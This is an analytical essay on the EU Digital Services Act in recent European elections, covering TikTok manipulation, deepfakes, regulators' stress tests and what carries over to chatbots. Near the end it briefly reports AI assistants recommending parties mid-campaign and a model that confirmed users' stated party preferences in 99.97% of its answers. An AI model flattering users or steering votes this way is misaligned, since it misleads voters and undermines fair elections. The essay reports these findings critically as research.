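Călin Georgescu, an independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Intelligence services then uncovered a coordinated TikTok campaign involving more than 25,000 accounts, as Quaritsch recounts. Some influencers had not disclosed that they were paid to promote a candidate, and some political content was labelled as entertainment. On 6 December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

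Alvarado Rincón, in *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy*, criticises the ruling because the court cited foreign interference, irregular political ads and one candidate's disproportionate exposure but proposed no benchmark for how severe manipulation must be before an election is unfair. Every campaign contains some disinformation, so without a benchmark a losing side can always claim there was too much.

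TikTok later reported that 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had mass-posted comments supporting Georgescu and the party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). That count is evidence of an attempt to manipulate the debate, but it doesn't measure how many votes changed. Software may have written some of the comments, though published reports describe fake profiles and paid influencers, not AI-made content.

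The Commission asked TikTok for information as soon as it received classified documents from the Romanian authorities. Tech Policy Press' *Will the DSA save democracy* reports that it opened proceedings on 17 December 2024 into TikTok's recommender system and its policies on political ads and paid political content. The Commission also ordered TikTok to preserve election data. Its response was quick for an investigation, but the court had already annulled the vote.

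The case is still unresolved. Dima (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în ancheta Comisiei Europene*, reports that on 8 October 2026, almost 22 months after the case opened, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it now included evidence from all other elections in Europe. A broader case may be stronger in court, but it has no obvious end if it takes in each new election. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament had already called the pace "unacceptably slow" in January.

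The Commission has made several preliminary findings against TikTok in a separate case opened in February 2024. Those of November 2026, for example, concern users' mental health, not elections, according to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026). The closest the Commission has come to an election finding was in May 2025, days before the run-off of Romania's repeated election, when it preliminarily found TikTok's advertising archive inadequate. Researchers need such an archive to spot deceptive ads, including election ads, according to the Commission statement quoted in Infostart's *Kihúzta a gyufát a TikTok* (2025). TikTok settled that part of the case with binding commitments in December 2025, seven months after the vote.

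Romania prepared better for the rerun election. Its regulator held a round table and a stress test in March 2025, and TikTok announced a team of 120 experts. But TikTok opened its election centre only ten days before the May elections. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) found that the centre gave little insight into what the company was doing in real time.

### Germany, February 2025

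In Germany the main concern was Elon Musk, who owned X and held a post in the US administration. He used X to promote the far-right AfD and interviewed its leader there. Critics suspected that he might also change X's algorithm in the party's favour. On 17 January the Commission demanded internal documents on X's recommender system, told the company to keep records of any changes until the end of the year, and sought technical access to check how posts spread.

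Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, invited Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat, TikTok and X to a round table. A week later, it ran a stress test with the Commission and the same companies, using fictional cases of deepfakes, fake account networks, incitement to violence and harassment meant to silence people. Telegram, which also carries a lot of political content, was not included. Euractiv reported that the companies passed. A drill can show that a company is reachable and knows who makes decisions, but it can't measure how many fakes the company misses in normal operation.

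During the campaign, observers reported that relevant profiles lacked election labels and that some political ads on Facebook contained disinformation and hate speech. Researchers also suspected that X's algorithm was biased. ISD's *Bridging policy and research under the DSA* (2026) describes a project that examined uneven amplification of political content on TikTok. Alvarado Rincón lists the misuse of generative AI among the campaign's issues but does not measure its extent.

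The result matched the polls, which is some evidence against a large late swing. It doesn't rule out a small one, or an earlier influence on opinion that the polls already reflected.

The German and Romanian regulators also read the same law differently. The head of the Bundesnetzagentur said the law did not allow preventive intervention, while his Romanian counterpart had called for TikTok's suspension after the first round in 2024.

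### Poland, May 2025

TikTok videos alleging electoral fraud drew millions of views in Poland, and a foreign campaign apparently bought Facebook ads. Observers also saw attempts to impersonate candidates. Democracy Reporting International's *Report September 2025* (2025) lists impersonation on TikTok among the threats across Poland, Germany and Romania.

Quaritsch does not mention any DSA step taken specifically for this election. Poland was also among the countries that were slow to give their national regulator its powers, according to Scott's *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (2026). It is unclear how quickly the platforms dealt with the fraud videos or whether the videos changed anyone's vote.

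The best evidence on generative AI and the Polish vote comes from an experiment in which researchers had chatbots argue for a candidate and measured volunteers' opinions before and after. Attitudes and voting intentions shifted by about 10 points in the Polish and Canadian versions, according to ABC's *La IA puede convencerte de a quién votar en las próximas elecciones*. In a US version with 2,306 volunteers, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot raised their rating of her by up to 4 points out of 100. The chatbots had instructions to persuade, so the results show what a campaign could attempt but don't measure how ordinary assistants affected Polish voters.

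### Hungary, April 2026

Most of what is known about the DSA in Hungary's election comes from people who opposed its use. Platforms and fact-checkers activated the Rapid Response System less than a month before the vote, and politicians in the government camp called this interference. There is little independent evidence on how many reports the fact-checkers sent, how platforms responded, or which parties' posts were affected. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe found ChatGPT and Gemini unreliable on voting questions but did not measure any effect on votes.

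### Spain, November 2026

Spain's early election was the first Spanish vote in which the Rapid Response System operated. Iberifier, a Spanish and Portuguese network of fact-checkers and universities, could send urgent reports to platforms from 2 November to 6 December, according to Infobae's *Iberifier crea un sistema de alerta de desinformación electoral a las plataformas* (2026). The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, also held a closed round table with Google, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Wikimedia and X, according to Europa Press' *Google, Meta, TikTok o X exponen ante CNMC medidas para mitigar riesgos*. OpenAI is not among the participants it names, although the Commission had designated ChatGPT two months earlier.

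The CNMC had little power of its own. In April 2026 the Spanish parliament voted 174 to 163 against giving it authority to investigate and fine companies, according to infoLibre's *El PP bloquea su aval a la CNMC como vigilante*. This mattered more for smaller services based in Spain than for the largest platforms, which the Commission supervises.

False claims of fraud were the main theme online. Spanish fact-checkers published about 300 articles before the vote, more than 80 of them about supposed fraud in postal voting, voting abroad or the count, according to RTVE's *29N* (2026). LaSexta's *Unas elecciones generales y más de 30 bulos* (2026) reports that members of the conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox had urged people not to vote by post, and that pro-Trump accounts on X repeated their claims.

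Much of this kind of material spreads on Telegram, which had not signed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation by May 2025. The analyst Marcelino Madrigal searched 18,542 Spanish-language channels and groups and found 20,240 posts since 2015 that alleged fraud in Spain. Posts originating with one politician, the MEP known as Alvise, drew 66% of the views, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Spanien-Wahl* (2026). Fraud claims were more than three times as common on election day and in the following week as at other times. The Rapid Response System covered exactly that week, though the Commission's guidelines recommend keeping measures in place for at least a month after a vote.

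Russian operators also took part, publishing fake reports in the style of CNN, Euronews and El País. In one case, they kept the first 36 seconds of a real CNN report on housing protests and replaced the rest of the audio with a claim that 12 people had died (Antena 3, *Rețeaua „Matrioșka*, 2026).

Generative AI was more visible in Spain than in the earlier elections. A deepfake showed the left-wing candidate Ada Colau singing and dancing, and a fake banner mocked the PP's leader. HuffPost Greece's *Εκλογές στην Ισπανία* reports that the PP itself altered a video of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, so that he wore Morocco's football shirt instead of Spain's and seemed to urge people to wear it. This is a difficult case for any election protocol, because the party published the video openly and could call it satire. A label would tell viewers that the scene was false without removing a political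 message.

Researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) and Science4Insights tested what AI assistants said about the election. In early October they put 61 questions to six assistants in four languages, 1,464 queries in all, according to UOC's *La IA entra en campaña para el 29-N* (2026). They repeated the test on 12 November, and Segre's *La IA vira hacia la derecha* reports those results.

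| Share of answers that directly chose a party | October | 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| ChatGPT | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Gemini | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude | 0.8% | 1.2% |

When ChatGPT did choose a party, it picked Sánchez's Socialists in 44.6% of cases in October and 20.9% in November. The researchers did not establish why, but they suspect the assistants' sources, because pages with opinion polls first appeared among ChatGPT's sources in November. ChatGPT had become more willing to recommend a party, and it also changed which party it favoured in the middle of a campaign. Somebody should have noticed and explained that change, and the DSA will give OpenAI a legal reason to do so from January 2027.

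The PP and Vox won a majority, with turnout near 80%. On TikTok, videos from the right had averaged 104,000 views against 26,000 for the left, according to Flash.gr's *Η αριστερά «κέρδισε» στα social media, αλλά η κάλπη την… τιμώρησε*. These figures don't show that TikTok decided the election, because parties that are gaining support also attract viewers.

### What Quaritsch found

Quaritsch compared the Romanian, German and Polish elections by checking the platforms' own risk reports against what journalists and civil society groups observed. The platforms wrote that they had effective measures against most of the risks they had identified. Outside observers often reported failures, such as political ads that a platform had not detected.

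She doesn't conclude that the platforms broke the law. The observers saw only part of what happened, and neither the DSA nor the guidelines define how well a measure must work in an election, so a platform that removes 90% of fake accounts within a day might be doing well or badly. By February 2026 the Commission had published no decision on elections that could have supplied a standard.

Her comparison also shows that the platforms' reports cover false content at length but devote too little space to political advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and large differences in candidates' reach. The DSA does not require platforms to give candidates equal reach, and such a rule would be hard to write because some candidates are more interesting to watch. But a platform could still report large differences and check whether its recommender system caused them.

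The European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the first two rounds of reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe election risks. The companies still mostly blamed outsiders rather than their own design.

Quaritsch attributes the uneven cooperation largely to politics. US companies have been reluctant, and they have less reason to cooperate while the Trump administration backs them and threatens trade retaliation over fines. X kept refusing researchers' requests for election data despite court defeats and a fine.

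The timing of one change fits her explanation. Around the start of 2025, platforms that had signed the EU's disinformation code cut their commitments by 31%, and their commitments to support fact-checkers by 64%, according to Alvarado Rincón. But the code was also about to become subject to yearly audits, which gives companies from any country a reason to promise less. Both causes probably contributed.

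### Do the tools favour one side?

Origo, a Hungarian news site, reports that Balázs Orbán, a senior politician in Hungary's governing party, accused the Commission and Meta of joining forces before the 2026 election. He said fact-checkers and groups funded by Brussels were filtering campaign content. Origo also reports that the Republican-majority US House Judiciary Committee stressed in February that the DSA's tools could weaken national voices critical of Brussels, and that the charge of foreign interference could be applied selectively.

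The European Conservative's *EU Online Censorship Poses “Systemic Threat” to Elections, Report Says* describes the EU's Digital Services Act as a way to press platforms to silence the political right before elections. MCC Brussels' *The managed ballot* alleges interference in the Romanian and Polish votes.

Responding for the Commission, Regnier says it doesn't care who wins and only wants the result to reflect the choice of citizens, without a technology executive stepping in. Iberifier's coordinator, Ramón Salaverría, says the Rapid Response System gives nobody the power to order a deletion, and that neither governments nor the Commission choose what to flag. Quaritsch also rejects the American claims, pointing out that the Commission has made no decision on elections.

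The charge that the Commission orders platforms to delete one side's lawful posts is poorly supported. Orbán's evidence, as Origo presents it, was a post on X by the commentator Mario Nawfal. A list of lawful posts that platforms had removed after a fact-checker reported them would be much stronger evidence. A national court annulled Romania's vote, and the DSA contains no power to do so, though critics tend to treat the annulment as a product of EU law. Sandbu (2026), in *The “Romanian Scenario” as a Security Risk*, traces how the annulment became a conspiracy story that people applied to disputes in other countries.

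A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Iberifier receives EU money, and a platform under investigation may feel pressure to act on a warning even if it is free to ignore it. Neutral rules can also affect parties unequally. If one side makes most of the false claims about postal voting, a fair system will flag that side more often, and its supporters will see bias. Spanish fact-checkers examined fakes aimed at candidates of both left and right, as well as fabricated polls favouring either side. This suggests that their published work was even-handed, but only a public record of what they flagged and what the platforms did could settle the question.

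Spain also had a case in which EU law restrained the government. In November, during the campaign, the Sánchez government called for TikTok's temporary suspension over child sexual abuse material. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), the threatened suspension conflicted with EU rules. The child-safety concern was serious, and public prosecutors took TikTok to court over it. But a government standing for re-election should not be able to suspend a platform on which its opponents do better, even for a good reason.

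### Why nobody can measure the effect

Researchers would test whether a measure works by comparing voters covered by it with similar voters who were not, but in a national election the same measures usually cover everyone at once. If faster removal of fake accounts changed a candidate's vote share by 0.3 percentage points, and polls were typically off by 2 points, the effect could decide a close race, but comparing polls with results would not reveal it.

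Several changes between Romania's two elections could also explain any fall in manipulation. TikTok labelled political accounts more carefully and hired more moderators, the regulator ran a stress test, and the annulment of the first vote made voters and journalists more alert.

Counts of removals are ambiguous too. A platform that removes twice as many fake accounts as before may have become better at finding them or may be facing twice as many. Researchers could tell which explanation is right with internal data, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first DSA reports and audits lacked specific data, metrics and methods, and that outsiders had little access to check them. Democracy Reporting International had to sue X for public data on the German election.

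The available judgments rest mostly on impressions. Unnamed EU officials told Europa Press that they had observed about twenty elections and that older problems, such as ads disguised as news and manipulation by bots, were now "much more attenuated". They may be right, but they published no figures, and the Commission supervises the system they were praising. Scott, by contrast, finds it hard to name any meaningful improvement in Europeans' experience online since early 2024, and thinks a fair verdict will take years.

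### How much of this carries over to chatbots?

Enforcement will probably be slow here too, so protection during a campaign depends on what the provider prepares and on the contacts regulators set up in advance. Spain's regulator should invite OpenAI to its next round table, whether or not ChatGPT's extra duties have begun.

The subjects of false claims also carry over, so providers can expect questions about postal votes, rigged counts and invented polls, and can test their answers before the campaign. They should also expect forgeries like the Russian copies of news sites. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a fake El País article may never see the strange web address that a social network user might notice.

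Evidence about fake accounts is less useful for chatbots. In Romania, manipulators used thousands of accounts to make a candidate look popular, which works on a public feed but not in a private conversation. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot would more likely plant web pages for it to find. Counting views does not work either, because each user gets a different answer, which the chatbot may adjust to what it knows about them. Xataka's *Consultar el voto con la IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model confirmed the user's stated party preference in 99.97% of its answers.

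It is also unclear how many voters could be affected. Xataka found no public data on how many Spaniards use chatbots to choose a party. Only 8% had used one for news in the previous week, though 54.8% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. The nearest figure is from Britain, where 13% of voters sought election information from chatbots in 2024.

A chatbot provider has an easier task than TikTok in one respect, because it produces the answers itself. A single change can correct all future answers to a question, whereas a social network has to find thousands of copies of a false video. But outsiders have much less evidence to work with than they had in Romania, where anyone who opened the app could at least see the campaign.
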